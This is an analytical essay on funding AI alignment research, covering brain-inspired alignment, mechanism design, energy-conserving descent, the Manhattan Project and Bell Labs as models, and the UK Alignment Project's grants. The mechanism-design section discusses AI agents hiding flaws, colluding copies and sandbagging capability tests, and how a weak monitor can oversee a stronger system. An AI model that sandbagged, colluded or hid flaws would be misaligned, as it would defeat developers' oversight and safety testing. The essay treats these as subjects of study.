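The roadmap also covers the work of the researcher Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into two parts. A learning subsystem builds knowledge and plans from experience. A steering subsystem, which is mostly innate, supplies the drives that make some outcomes feel good and others bad. Many AI systems are similarly divided into a network that learns and a reward signal that directs it. Engineers know a lot about the learning part, but they write reward signals largely by trial and error. If scientists worked out how the steering subsystem produces compassion, guilt or a wish for approval, engineers might be able to write a reward signal that makes an AI system care about people.

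The clearest example of the difficulty is explaining how overlap could survive learning. Suppose a child's brain uses the same neurons for "I eat a cookie" and "my friend eats a cookie", so the child expects a sweet taste when the friend eats. When no taste follows, ordinary learning should correct the prediction, and after enough cookies the overlap should disappear. Yet adults still feel for their friends, so either the error is too small to matter or the brain has a mechanism that protects the overlap. An AI developer would need to know which, because if a company makes a model kinder and then trains it further to win contracts or close sales, the later training might undo the kindness.

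Biological motivation also differs from the usual AI objective in that it can be satisfied. A comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* points out that most biological needs have a best range, so too much is as harmful as too little. A person who has eaten enough stops looking for food, whereas a system that maximises a score keeps trying to raise it. This feature would be fairly easy to copy, and researchers working on mild optimisation are already trying to do so.

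There is little evidence that a reward signal copied from human social instincts would keep a capable AI system well behaved. Brain scans of altruists show a correlation in people, the self-modelling study shows that networks can become simpler, and the artificial empathy experiment took place on a small grid. None of these studies tests the idea. Shallow Review describes the agenda as depending partly on a learning algorithm that nobody has invented yet.

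Human brains produce jealousy, revenge and a taste for power as well as compassion, and people with normal social instincts have often done terrible things to those they saw as outsiders. Copying the brain's circuits without knowing what each one does could give an AI system the wrong drives along with the right ones. Supporters can answer that this is a reason to study the circuits before anyone builds such a system, but doing so makes the agenda slower.

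That slowness is a large part of why so few people work on this research. It requires neuroscientists, animal experiments and years of work, and it gives a company nothing to sell along the way. It would be most useful for AI systems that learn more like brains than today's language models do. Governments already fund a great deal of brain research, so a public funder could add questions about social instincts to existing projects at modest cost. The research would be a poor choice for a funder who expects very capable AI within three years.

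### Mechanism design

Economists have long studied how to get good results from people whose motives they cannot see. An auctioneer does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, but can choose rules that make it in each bidder's interest to bid honestly. Designing such rules is called mechanism design. A closely related field, information design, studies who should learn what and when. The Alignment Project is paying Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues to apply both to AI.

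*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models a developer who knows neither an AI system's preferences nor its capabilities, but can still choose how to reward it and what to permit. It helps the developer that a system can hide capabilities it has but cannot pass a test that requires capabilities it lacks.

One of their examples shows how to reward two AI agents so that each does best by telling the truth. For instance, suppose both agents inspect a computer program that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, both see a pass. If it is unsafe, exactly one of them, chosen at random, finds the flaw. Both agents want the program released whether or not it is safe, so an agent that finds the flaw has an incentive to hide it.

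The developer cannot check the program, but can compare the two reports. An agent that sees a pass should believe there is a two-thirds chance that the other saw a pass too. An agent that finds the flaw knows for certain that the other saw a pass. Each report therefore implies a prediction about the other agent's report, and the developer can score that prediction with the rule

score = 2*q* − (sum of the squares of the predicted probabilities)

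where *q* is the probability that the prediction gave to what the other agent actually reported. A report of "pass" predicts "pass" with probability 2/3 and "flaw" with probability 1/3, so the squares add up to 5/9. The scores are:

| Agent's report | Other agent reports "pass" | Other agent reports "flaw" |
|---|---|---|
| "Pass" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Flaw" | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that finds the flaw earns 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. An agent that sees a pass expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from reporting it and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 from inventing a flaw. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. If a release is worth 1 point to each agent, the developer can multiply all the scores by 5. Honesty then scores 10/9 of a point more than lying, which outweighs the 1 point an agent could gain by lying to secure the release. The developer releases the program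 only if both agents report a pass, and this decision is always right.

The rule is vulnerable to collusion. Two agents that always report "pass" score 7/9 each, while two honest agents average 2/3. Each would do slightly better by breaking such a pact, but two copies of the same model might keep it. The rule also requires the developer to know exactly what each agent would believe about the other, and to offer rewards large enough to outweigh any other goals the agents have. Bergemann and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and their examples as deliberately simple. But they cite a 2026 experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which peer scoring recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost when researchers trained them to deceive.

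Bergemann and colleagues' analysis of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, has more immediate use, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all tie a model's release to its results on tests of dangerous capabilities. They prove that if the most capable models are also the most misaligned, the developer can do no better than to set the same limit for every model, so testing achieves nothing. In one of their examples, a developer would ideally limit a model of capability 1 to actions of size 0.7, but could let a better aligned model of capability 0.75 take actions up to 0.75. The stronger model would then get more freedom by pretending to be the weaker one. If more capable models are better aligned, testing works as well as if the developer had full information.

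They also examine a weak but fairly trustworthy AI monitor that oversees a stronger system, and measure the human's loss by the squared error of the final action. Suppose the monitor has a bias of 0.1 and the stronger system sometimes has a bias of 0.3. If the stronger system is biased 5 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 0.0045 when the monitor can only approve or veto its actions, and 0.01 when the monitor controls its rewards. If the system is biased half the time, the veto gives a loss of 0.045 and control of rewards still gives 0.01. Giving the monitor control of rewards is therefore better than giving it a veto only when the stronger system is quite likely to be misaligned. The paper also shows how to restrict the monitor's choice of rewards so as to avoid the loss altogether, whatever the monitor's bias, but only in this simple model.

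Critics may object that AI systems do not have preferences in the way that bidders do. Bergemann and colleagues reply that the theory needs only consistent choices, and that commercial pressure will make AI systems more consistent. That is plausible, but a consistent system still may not respond to rewards as the theory assumes, especially once training and its rewards have ended.

This agenda is neglected mostly because few economists work on AI alignment and few alignment researchers know the economics. Google DeepMind already has some interest in it, since Andrew Koh also has a post there. The theory costs little more than salaries, and the obvious next step is to test the rules on real models, including copies of the same model that might collude. According to UK AISI, the project will also study what AI systems should remember. Unlike an employer dealing with a person, a developer can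 make an AI system forget what it has learned about a test or a user.

### Energy Conserving Descent

Developers train a network by changing its parameters step by step to reduce its loss. People often picture this as a ball rolling through a landscape in which height represents loss. In the usual methods, friction slows the ball until it settles in one of many valleys, and nobody can predict which. This unpredictability is a safety problem if one valley contains a model that helps people and another contains a model that only appears to.

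In *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI* (2022), Stanford physicists G. Bruno De Luca and Eva Silverstein proposed an optimization method that behaves like a ball rolling without friction. The idea grew out of work connecting network training with theories of how the early universe expanded. The ball never loses energy, but it becomes heavier as the loss falls, so it slows down and spends most of its time where the loss is low. *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent* (2026) explains that this is fundamentally different from ordinary gradient descent, which slows down by losing energy.

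De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein (2023), in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning*, give the equations for an improved version. If *F* is the loss, *F*₀ is the target loss and *E* is the constant energy, then

speed² = *E* (*F* − *F*₀)^η

where η is a setting that the developer chooses. The ball's path is chaotic, which means that it explores the landscape thoroughly and in the long run visits each point with a known probability density, proportional to

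(*F* − *F*₀)^(−η*n*/2)

for a network with *n* parameters. Take ten parameters, a target loss of zero and η = 1. A point with half the loss of another is then 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. With η = 2 it is 1,024 times as likely. Ordinary training methods come with no formula of this kind.

Singular learning theory has the same aim but is exact only for an ideal learner. De Luca and Silverstein avoid that problem by switching to a training method with a known distribution. If this works, a developer could estimate the odds of a misaligned solution before training and change the data or settings to lower those odds.

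Early results show that the method is a reasonable way to train small networks. De Luca and colleagues report an average accuracy of 74.8 per cent across their experiments, compared with 74.1 for Adam, one of the most widely used methods, and 73.1 for ordinary gradient descent with momentum. The method did best on images. On a set of language tasks, which are closer to frontier labs' work, it scored 83.3 and a variant of Adam scored 83.5. The researchers repeated most experiments only a few times.

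Large language models caused a further problem because their attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, have many symmetries. Some of the layers' parameters can rotate together without changing the output. In physics, such a symmetry creates a conserved quantity, as with the angular momentum of a spinning top, and a conserved quantity can keep the ball from exploring freely. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) reports that adding fixed, untrained values to the attention layers breaks the symmetry and substantially improves the method's performance.

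With a grant from the Alignment Project, Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test the method on larger models and try to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. This is the right experiment, because being able to predict training in theory may not make it controllable in practice. The formula describes where a network's parameters end up in the long run, and a network with billions of parameters may need far longer to explore the possibilities than any company would train it. The formula also depends only on the loss, so if an honest model and a deceptive one have the same loss, the odds of getting one rather than the other depend on how much of the parameter space each kind occupies. Nobody knows how to calculate that for a large network.

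Companies have little reason to pay for this work. They have spent years tuning their systems around Adam and similar methods, so a replacement that performs about equally well would not justify switching. If the method turned out to be clearly better, they would adopt it at once and might build more capable AI faster. Public money is therefore best spent on finding out whether anyone can use the predictions to make a model safer, since companies would skip that question.

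### When neglect is deserved

A funder that favours ideas because they are neglected could end up with ideas that experts rejected for good reason. Suppose that 10 out of 100 ideas are good, and that experts reject 90 per cent of the bad ones but also half of the good ones, because unusual ideas are hard to judge. They accept 14 ideas, of which 5 are good, and reject 86, of which 5 are also good. An accepted idea then has a 36 per cent chance of being good and a rejected one about 6 per cent, while an idea that nobody has examined still has a 10 per cent chance.

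A funder should find out whether experts have rejected an idea or have never looked at it. Mechanism design and Energy Conserving Descent mostly belong to the second group, because the people who understand them work in other departments. Self-other overlap has received some scrutiny, including specific criticisms that its supporters have only partly answered. AE Studio itself raised the doubts about timing for brain–computer interfaces.

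AE Studio reports that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers in its survey expected today's methods to solve alignment before AGI. That is a reason to look for new ideas, but not evidence for any particular one. AE Studio also advertises a comment on self-other overlap by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, which begins "Not obviously stupid on a very quick skim", but such brief praise is not much better evidence.

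Specific objections are more useful because a funder can ask what experiment would answer them and how much it would cost. Comparing self-other overlap with ordinary fine-tuning would take a few days, and if an idea's supporters haven't run such a short test, a funder should ask why. Energy Conserving Descent needs a larger trial, which is a sensible use of a grant. Brain-inspired alignment has no quick, decisive test, but a funder could pay for a narrower one, such as building one proposed social instinct into a simple agent and checking whether the instinct survives further training.

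The funder also has to consider whether success could do harm. *Assessment of AI safety agendas* argues that people who compare projects by their scale, neglect and chance of success should also consider the risk that the work makes things worse. It gives reinforcement learning from neural feedback as an example. A system rewarded when it detects a certain pattern of brain activity might learn to produce that pattern directly, without doing anything the person values. A small grant limits the funder's financial loss but not the damage if the project publishes a dangerous method.

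UK AISI judged the more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project's first round on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team, but not on how neglected the approach was. That seems right, because knowing that an approach is neglected helps a funder estimate how much a grant would add to existing work, but not much in judging whether the work is any good.

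## The Manhattan Project and Bell Labs as models

AE Studio wants alignment research to learn from the Manhattan Project and Bell Labs, which had little in common. The Manhattan Project was a wartime rush to build one weapon. Its first test explosion came about two and a half years after President Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale production. Bell Labs was a permanent laboratory where scientists could study a question for years before the answer led to better telephones.

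### A slow start

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany was probably working on them. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), shows how cautiously the government responded. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The government first spent money on the research in February 1940, when it provided $6,000. Before that, the army and navy had given scientists nothing, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Universities did most of the early research and private foundations paid for most of it, much as charities now pay for a lot of the alignment research outside AI companies.

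In June 1940, Vannevar Bush, an engineer and science administrator, took less than ten minutes to persuade President Roosevelt to create a National Defense Research Committee, which took over the uranium work and had its own money. A year later he moved to a stronger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and reported directly to the president. The Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development* describes the new office as a direct result of the earlier committee's deficiencies.

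Even after the research was better organised, scientists did not know whether a bomb was possible. Two scientific reviews in the summer of 1941 supported more research but did not promise a weapon soon. Britain's MAUD Committee then reported that about ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would be enough for a bomb, which could be ready in two years. Briggs locked the British findings in a safe without telling the American committee, so the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to press the case in person. *Industrializing a small field*, a 2026 forum post, retells this story to urge AI safety funders to recruit senior scientists instead of waiting for applications.

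Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* records that Bush's deputy, James Conant, announced an "all out" effort on 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The army took charge of construction in 1942 and that September gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days Groves had arranged to buy a factory site in Tennessee that the previous commander had hesitated over.

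By then, three years had passed since Einstein's letter. The government moved fast only when it was at war and had a credible British report that the weapon would work. Alignment researchers have no equivalent report, because nobody can yet say what a solution would require or how long it would take.

The early cost estimates were also far too low. In November 1941 a scientific panel estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. By the end of the war, Groves had spent about $2.2 billion on the whole project. Martin and Halina put this at about $30 billion in today's money in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, somewhat more than Hammond's $24 billion. Most of the money paid for factories and the towns around them. When copper ran short, the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind magnets. Alignment research needs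 no such factories, so the total is a poor guide to how much money the field could use well.

### Several routes to the bomb

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by a tiny difference in weight. Plutonium is easier to separate, but engineers first had to make it in a nuclear reactor, and nobody had built one. The table shows scientists' early view of each route and its outcome.

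| Route | Early opinion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge: spin uranium gas so that the lighter atoms collect near the centre | Many scientists' favourite, with much of the early funding | Cancelled in November 1942 because parts kept failing |
| Gaseous diffusion: push the gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes per square inch | The British committee's choice | Produced partly enriched uranium, after long trouble with the barrier |
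| Electromagnetic separation: bend a beam of charged atoms with magnets | Dismissed by the British committee | Broke down repeatedly, but completed the enrichment |
| Thermal diffusion: collect the lighter atoms near the hot wall of a pipe | Dismissed by the British and set aside by the Americans | Added in 1944 as a first stage |
| Plutonium from a reactor | Dismissed by the British committee | Used in the test explosion and the Nagasaki bomb |

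In May 1942, the project's leaders could not tell which method would be fastest. Conant warned that if they dropped some, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". They therefore recommended preparing for production with all four methods then under consideration. In November they cancelled the centrifuge and decided to build the other three at full scale without trying them in pilot plants first.

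The Manhattan Project is better evidence for funding a range of approaches than AE Studio's examples of fringe ideas that later succeeded. The British scientists were right that a bomb was feasible, but they dismissed three of the four routes that later supplied material for one. However, the Americans chose among a handful of methods whose physics they understood, rather than funding every unusual idea.

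By the spring of 1944 no uranium plant was working well enough. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs, suggested using thermal diffusion to enrich uranium slightly before it went to the other plants. The physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on the method for the navy, outside the Manhattan Project. Abelson's plant had 100 columns, and Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant with 2,142 columns running. By April 1945 it was clear that uranium should go through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation.

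*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) points out that earlier writers treated parallel research as a contest in which managers eventually pick a winner. The Manhattan Project's managers instead combined the competing methods and added one they had rejected. The portfolio formula counts only agendas that succeed alone, so it would have scored all three uranium plants as failures.

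Lenfle explains that the plants were easy to combine because each took in uranium and put out more enriched uranium. Alignment agendas have no such common product. For example, combining a theorem about debate with a tool for changing a model's internal values would require further research. A funder could make agendas easier to combine by having teams test their methods on the same open models.

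Los Alamos also pursued more than one bomb design. The gun design fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. The implosion design used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, which nobody had done. Oppenheimer gave the gun priority and kept a small group on implosion as a backup.

In April 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor reached the laboratory. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would have gone off too early and fizzled. By July it was clear that the gun design could not work with plutonium. Oppenheimer took two weeks to reorganise the laboratory around implosion, the backup design, without which the money already spent on plutonium would have been wasted. A uranium gun bomb destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, and a plutonium implosion bomb destroyed Nagasaki three days later.

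Lenfle argues that all of this required powerful central management. Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few people who could see the entire project, and they had the authority to move staff and money from one route to another. At Los Alamos, a weekly meeting let scientists learn how their work fitted with everyone else's. With the many separate organisations that AE Studio wants, nobody would be able to notice that a failing project could rescue another one.

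### How Bell Labs worked

Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, whose Bell System dominated the American telephone industry. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 the Bell System owned or controlled 98 per cent of the facilities for long-distance calls and 85 per cent of the facilities for local calls. Its manufacturing company, Western Electric, made more than 90 per cent of the country's telecommunications equipment.

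The government regulated AT&T's rate of return, allowing the monopoly to charge enough to cover its approved costs and earn a fair profit. AT&T could include research in those costs, so telephone customers paid for it. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* describes this as a "research tax" on every call. In 1974 Bell Labs spent more than $500 million on nonmilitary research and development, or about 2 per cent of AT&T's gross revenues, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The End of AT&T*.

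AT&T also had less reason than most firms to let someone else pay for research. It owned most of the telephone network, so it received most of the benefit when the network improved. AI companies compete with each other and have no guaranteed profit. A government could imitate the arrangement by taxing all of them to fund alignment research, but that would be a heavier intervention than light governance.

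When AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would help with telephones. Its first head of research wanted to cover chemistry, magnetism and acoustics, and even physiology, psychology and meteorology. By 1950 it had 6,000 employees. A third were professional scientists and engineers, about 1 per cent of the US total. Only a small part of the staff did research in the strict sense. Some years after the breakup of the Bell System, MIT Technology Review counted about 1,300 researchers in a workforce of roughly 24,000. Most of the others turned ideas into working equipment.

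The transistor shows why it helped to have theorists and experimenters in one place. Early attempts at Bell Labs to amplify electrical signals with a semiconductor failed. The theorist John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the material's surface were blocking the electric field. Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* describes how Bell Labs then encouraged Bardeen and the experimenter Walter Brattain to study these electrons instead of insisting on a device. More than a year later, in November 1947, they made a chance discovery that led to the first transistor.

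In *The Link Between Science and Invention*, Nelson (1962) used the invention of the transistor at Bell Labs to study how an industrial laboratory decides what research to do. The Roots of Progress' *Shuttling between science and invention* concludes from Nelson's account that neither the research nor the researchers fitted neatly into "basic" or "applied". A theory explained why a device had failed, experiments to test the theory led to a better device, and Bell Labs had the engineers to develop it.

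Alignment has a similar gap between theorists and the engineers who train real models. Separate public grants for each group will do little to close it. Paying a theorist and a few engineers to work together for five years would be closer to what Bell Labs did. Bell Labs scientists were free to pursue new interests, but those whose interests proved useless to the company eventually had to return to its main work or leave.

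According to the National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006), AT&T, as a monopoly, felt little pressure to improve its services and adopted some of Bell Labs' technologies slowly or not at all. Failing to adopt new methods would be a worse fault in an alignment programme, because they protect people only once developers use them.

### What happened when the patents became free

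In 1949 the US government sued AT&T for monopolising telephone equipment and asked the court to separate it from Western Electric. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the split. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3 per cent of all US patents then in force, free of charge to nearly anyone who asked. Until then, AT&T had typically charged between 1 and 6 per cent of the licensee's net sales price.

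Watzinger and colleagues measured the decree's effect by counting how often later patents cited the Bell patents. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technology class that had been cited equally often by 1949. Citations to both groups followed the same path until 1954. The Bell patents received more citations from 1955, when companies could already expect free licences. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, compared with the 0.115 the researchers would have expected without the decree.

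Citations increased by 17 per cent, or around 1,000 extra citations over five years. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 per cent, and large, old companies by about 6 per cent. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later called the lawsuit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry.

Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry that the government had sued AT&T to open up. Anybody could now use Bell's patents to make telephone equipment, but AT&T's operating companies still bought theirs from Western Electric, so newcomers had almost no one to sell to. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) confirm in the journal version of the study that the increase in innovation was lasting but occurred only in other industries.

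Patent citations are an imperfect measure, since examiners add some of them and a cited invention may not be valuable. But the comparison is careful, and it is a good reason for a public alignment programme to make its results free. AT&T's own inventors built on the patents less after the decree, but this loss was smaller than the gain elsewhere. The researchers think regulated profits limited the loss. An AI company without such profits might cut its alignment research more if a government forced it to give away the results, so it is safer to make free release a condition of public grants from the start.

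The free patents had no effect in telecommunications, where manufacturers that could not sell to AT&T had little use for them. A public alignment programme could face a similar problem. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they decide which alignment methods to use, so the programme could publish an excellent method that none of them adopts. Rosenblatt and Berg's later idea of attaching alignment requirements to large defence contracts would address this problem better than research grants alone.

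### How well alignment fits either model

The table compares alignment research with both models on the points that matter most to the analogy.

| | Manhattan Project | Bell Labs | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the goal defined? | Yes, a bomb that an aircraft could carry | Broadly, better and cheaper communication | Only loosely, and researchers disagree about what would count as a solution |
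| Is the basic science known? | Mostly, though not the engineering | Partly, and the laboratory added to it | Mostly not |
| Can anyone test success? | Yes, with one explosion | Yes, by using the device | Only in part, because a method may pass on today's models and fail on stronger ones |
| Who owns the results? | The US government, in secret | AT&T, which had to share its older patents after 1956 | Researchers publish many methods, but companies own the leading models |
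| Is there a rival? | Germany, as the Allies believed | Hardly any | Other companies and countries, mainly in building AI |

Martin and Halina's main objection is that the Manhattan Project began with well-developed basic science. By 1942 physicists had studied the atom for about half a century, and the project needed very little new nuclear physics. It spent its money on a difficult but clear engineering problem. Martin and Halina argue that a crash programme is a much riskier investment in a field whose principles are unknown or still changing.

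Martin and Halina were writing in 2019 about building general AI. The objection has since lost some of its force there, because AI companies have built very capable systems without a settled theory of intelligence. But those companies could use test scores to tell which changes to keep. Alignment researchers have no score they can trust in the same way, so the objection is stronger against a crash programme for alignment than against one to build general AI.

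Lenfle's account of the Manhattan Project provides a reply. The physics was clear in outline, but little else was. In October 1942 Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they had estimated the material needed for a bomb. He expected an error of 25 or 50 per cent, but they said they were probably right within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Lenfle argues that parallel routes are meant for this situation, in which managers cannot even list everything that might go wrong.

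The reply works for research but not for large-scale construction. Groves did not know which factory would succeed, but everyone knew what the factories had to produce. Alignment researchers are often unsure of both. Lenfle also thinks that, with more time, the project's managers would probably have invested in fundamental research before development. Governments can sensibly fund many cheap lines of research at once, but they have much less reason to spend billions applying one at full scale before anyone knows whether it works.

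Haste caused setbacks even when the physics was sound. The first electromagnetic unit in Tennessee leaked and short-circuited, and Groves had to shut it down in December 1943. The first four units did not run together until April, four months late. Engineers could clean the magnet coils and start again, but a developer that relied on an untested alignment method for a very powerful system might not get another attempt.

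The idea of a race against a rival nation also fits building AI better than aligning it. The Allies feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Americans would be safer if Chinese researchers found and published a reliable alignment method. AE Studio hopes that the first country to solve alignment will gain a lasting lead. The prospect of that lead would give the country a reason to keep its method secret, which would leave everyone else's systems dangerous.

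Martin and Halina add that the Manhattan Project had an unusual supply of skilled people. Many of Europe's best physicists had fled to the United States in the 1930s, and the war allowed the government to put nearly all the relevant experts to work on one goal. Today the companies building AI employ many of the people an alignment project would need, and no government is likely to conscript them.

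Bell Labs is a better model than the Manhattan Project for a field with unsettled science, because the Manhattan Project started from principles that physicists already understood. But Bell Labs' methods took decades, so the Manhattan Project is the better model for speed. AE Studio's case would be strongest if alignment researchers had either decades to work or a similarly well-understood science. If very capable AI is close, they may have neither, and a government would have to combine the long, secure funding for theory that Bell Labs had with a manager who, as in the Manhattan Project, has the authority to reassign people quickly when a result changes the priorities.

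### Building AI or aligning it

People who ask for a Manhattan Project for AI often want a more powerful system rather than a safer one. Martin and Halina quote Ron Brachman, a former head of cognitive systems research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who thought such a project would probably be needed to create an AI system as competent as a three-year-old. The commission that advised Congress in 2024 also wanted the project to win a race to AGI. Like the original Manhattan Project, these proposals involve building a product and beating a rival.

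Writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond chose the Manhattan Project as a model because it tried to master atomic weapons, not to slow their construction. Hammond wants the government to train some AI models to misbehave on purpose, since a private company could not safely run such experiments. Hammond acknowledges that training much larger models in government data centres could accidentally create a superintelligence, but would rather take that risk under controlled conditions and perhaps catch a dangerous system while it is misbehaving.

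An alignment project with no plan to build stronger models could publish most of its findings, would not need to outspend the AI companies, and could start with hundreds of small teams instead of a few huge sites. It would need access to frontier models, but not a mandate to build the next one. A government that wants this kind of project should say so in the law that creates it.

The Manhattan Project also shows how a programme can outlast its original purpose. Its founders feared a German bomb. In 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued, and the United States used the bombs against Japan. The Franck Report, written by physicists in Chicago, had urged the government not to use the bomb in war and warned of an arms race. The physicists had no say in the decision. Scientists who join a combined project because they want AI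 to be safe might have as little control over what it builds.

### Neither was lightly governed

The history does not support AE Studio's presentation of both models as examples of lightweight governance. The army ran the Manhattan Project. Vannevar Bush barred foreign-born scientists from the committee in charge of uranium research, though refugees had done much to start that research. He also stopped physicists from publishing on uranium. Many workers learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

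Supporters could reply that they mean freedom for the people doing the research. Groves could commit hundreds of millions of dollars to an unproven process without waiting for a peacetime review, and scientists at Los Alamos could discuss their work openly with each other. Gosling writes that secrecy let the project's leaders make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. The reply is fair as a point about procedure, and a public funder should avoid making researchers spend months on paperwork. But Groves was free of red tape because the government had taken control of the whole project. Nobody proposes to give the head of an alignment programme that much power over AI companies, and AE Studio would presumably oppose it.

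Bell Labs scientists also had a lot of freedom, even though the government tightly restricted AT&T, which paid them. Regulators limited AT&T's profits, the consent decree kept it out of other industries, and the Justice Department sued it again in 1974. That case led to the breakup of the Bell System in 1984, which ended the fees that had funded much of the laboratory's research. But rate regulation had also let AT&T charge its customers for Bell Labs, and the consent decree had made the laboratory's inventions more useful to everyone else. After the breakup, American inventors filed 19 per cent more telecommunications patents, and companies outside the old Bell System accounted for the increase.

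None of this proves that strict rules would help alignment research. The government wrote AT&T's rules to control prices and competition, not to prevent a catastrophe. But anyone who cites Bell Labs as a model should include the regulated monopoly, because its revenue funded the lab.

### New versions of Bell Labs

Quartz reported in late 2025 that several wealthy investors and the US government were trying to revive the Bell Labs model. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank backed Episteme, a research organisation in San Francisco. Periodic Labs raised more than $300 million to build AI systems that run physical experiments, and hired more than 20 researchers from OpenAI, Meta and Google. The White House announced the Genesis Mission, which is meant to unite the Energy Department's national laboratories in using AI for scientific discovery.

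These projects aim to use AI to speed up science, not to align it. Their funding is also less secure than Bell Labs' was. Telephone customers paid for Bell Labs every month regardless of what it discovered, whereas Periodic Labs will eventually have to satisfy its investors. Government funding can also be unstable. While the White House was promoting the Genesis Mission, it proposed a 2026 budget that would have cut federal research and development by 22 per cent and halved the National Science Foundation's funding.

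Within alignment, Resolution is a closer match to Bell Labs because it plans to bring theorists and engineers together. But even at its target size, it will be tiny compared with Bell Labs, and its grant will run out. A government could help most by promising such groups ten years of funding, which few private investors would do, and by requiring them to publish whatever they can safely share.

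## How current public programmes choose and pay for projects

Governments have so far offered alignment researchers much shorter commitments than Bell Labs gave its scientists. AI Forge, the main American programme, makes twelve-month awards, and a smaller American trial offered two weeks of engineering at a time. Britain ran a larger and more open competition, but within six months of announcing the winners it no longer expected to run another that year.

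### How the Alignment Project chose its grants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accepted applications for the Alignment Project for six weeks from 30 July 2025. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants had 500 words on the first form for the problem and their approach, 500 for what they would deliver and when, and 200 for the budget. They also listed five relevant pieces of earlier work. They had to apply through a university, a nonprofit or a company, but did not need any background in alignment.

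UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a UK AISI "research sponsor". Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the proposals, and sponsors had no vote on the teams they had helped. Sixty projects won grants.

About 7 per cent of applicants received funding. The first stage eliminated seven in eight, and six in ten of those who reached the second stage were funded. UK AISI had planned to finish the first stage in a week, probably without expecting so many applications. Its reviewers would have had to assess more than 110 a day to do so.

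If the fund lost good unusual ideas, it most likely lost them at that stage, when a busy reader had 500 words to judge from. UK AISI could find out how often this happens by asking a second group of reviewers, who have more time and don't know the first decision, to assess a random sample of the rejected applications. That would cost very little compared with the grants.

Under the guidance on the five criteria, an innovative proposal had to go beyond incremental improvements to existing work. A feasible one needed clear objectives and a realistic timetable, and an actionable one needed tangible outputs and an explanation of how people would use them. Reviewers also looked at the team's track record.

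Each of these is reasonable, but the last three favour people who can say in advance what they will produce. That is hard for a mathematician who thinks an idea has one chance in twenty of working. Such an applicant can best deal with this by promising to find out whether the idea works, since a proof that it cannot work is also a tangible output.

UK AISI took neglect into account before anyone applied, by deliberately concentrating The Alignment Project's research agenda on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Reviewers could then judge proposals within those areas on their quality. This is better than giving each proposal extra marks for being unpopular, because the funder has to defend its view of what is underrated once, in public, where researchers can argue with it.

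### Who paid and who had a say

The Alignment Project started with about £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several charities and investors, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The announcement does not give the taxpayers' share, so the fund is weaker evidence of what governments will spend than its total suggests.

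Under the guidance, each funder in the coalition could review applications and score them by its own criteria. Anthropic, a backer from the start, could therefore mark down research that might show its own safety methods to be inadequate, though there is no sign that it did so. OpenAI probably had little influence on the first round, because it joined only when the government announced the grants. People who train frontier models can often tell that a plan will fail for practical reasons, so a programme justified mainly by its independence from AI companies should let them comment on proposals but not score them.

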